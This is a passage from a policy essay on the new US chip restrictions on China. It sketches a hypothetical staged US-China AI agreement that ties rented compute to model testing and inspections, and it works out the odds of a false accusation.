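The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December, and the House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip restrictions have a good chance of becoming law. The president could not then offer China any chip comparable to a Blackwell until about the middle of 2028. If the ban does lapse then, the date might help in negotiations, because Congress would have 18 months of Chinese behaviour to judge before deciding whether to extend it.

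According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. But a Chinese company has little reason to plan around a supply of chips that depends on one president's signature.

### A staged agreement, as an illustration

No government has proposed the following plan. It starts with the promises that are easiest to check and uses the form of compute that is easiest to withdraw.

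| | Step 1: first 6 months | Step 2: next 12 months | Step 3: after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | Agree on a danger level and try out the tests on models that are already public | Review models before release and allow no open weights above that level | Audit the security of weights and admit inspectors to a few data centres |
| The United States also | Gives no chips | Licenses rented compute equal to 20,000 H200s, three months at a time | Doubles the compute and licenses it for a year at a time |
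| Main check | Each side repeats the other's tests | Testers download every major release | Visits and interviews |
| After a breach | Talks stop | Washington withdraws a quarter of the compute | The deal returns to step 2 |

The most debatable number is how much compute to offer. By the earlier calculation, 20,000 H200s could do 10²⁶ operations in about five months, which is more than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models. An offer that large would interest Chinese labs, but it would also let one train a frontier model between licence renewals. A smaller offer would be safer but might not be enough to get a promise in return.

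Step 1 could fail if the two governments can't agree on what counts as dangerous, but neither would have lost anything. Step 3 might never begin, because it is the first step that would let a rival see inside a data centre. If the deal started in early 2027, step 3 would also come a few months before an American presidential election.

The plan would most likely break down in step 2, over the first disputed release. Suppose Chinese labs publish 12 strong open-weight models in the year, all of them below the agreed level, and the American tests wrongly flag a safe model 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false accusation is

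1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

So even if China kept its word completely, there would be nearly an even chance of a dispute within a year. Beijing would demand the evidence, and Washington would be reluctant to hand over its questions about biological weapons. Members of Congress would ask why the United States was still renting compute to China.

An agreed second test before any penalty would greatly reduce the risk of a wrongful penalty. If the two tests' errors were independent, the chance of a false accusation surviving both would be about 3 percent a year. The actual chance would be higher, because two testers using the same definition of danger can make the same mistake. A retest also takes time, and if the accusation is true, people will be downloading the model while the two governments check.
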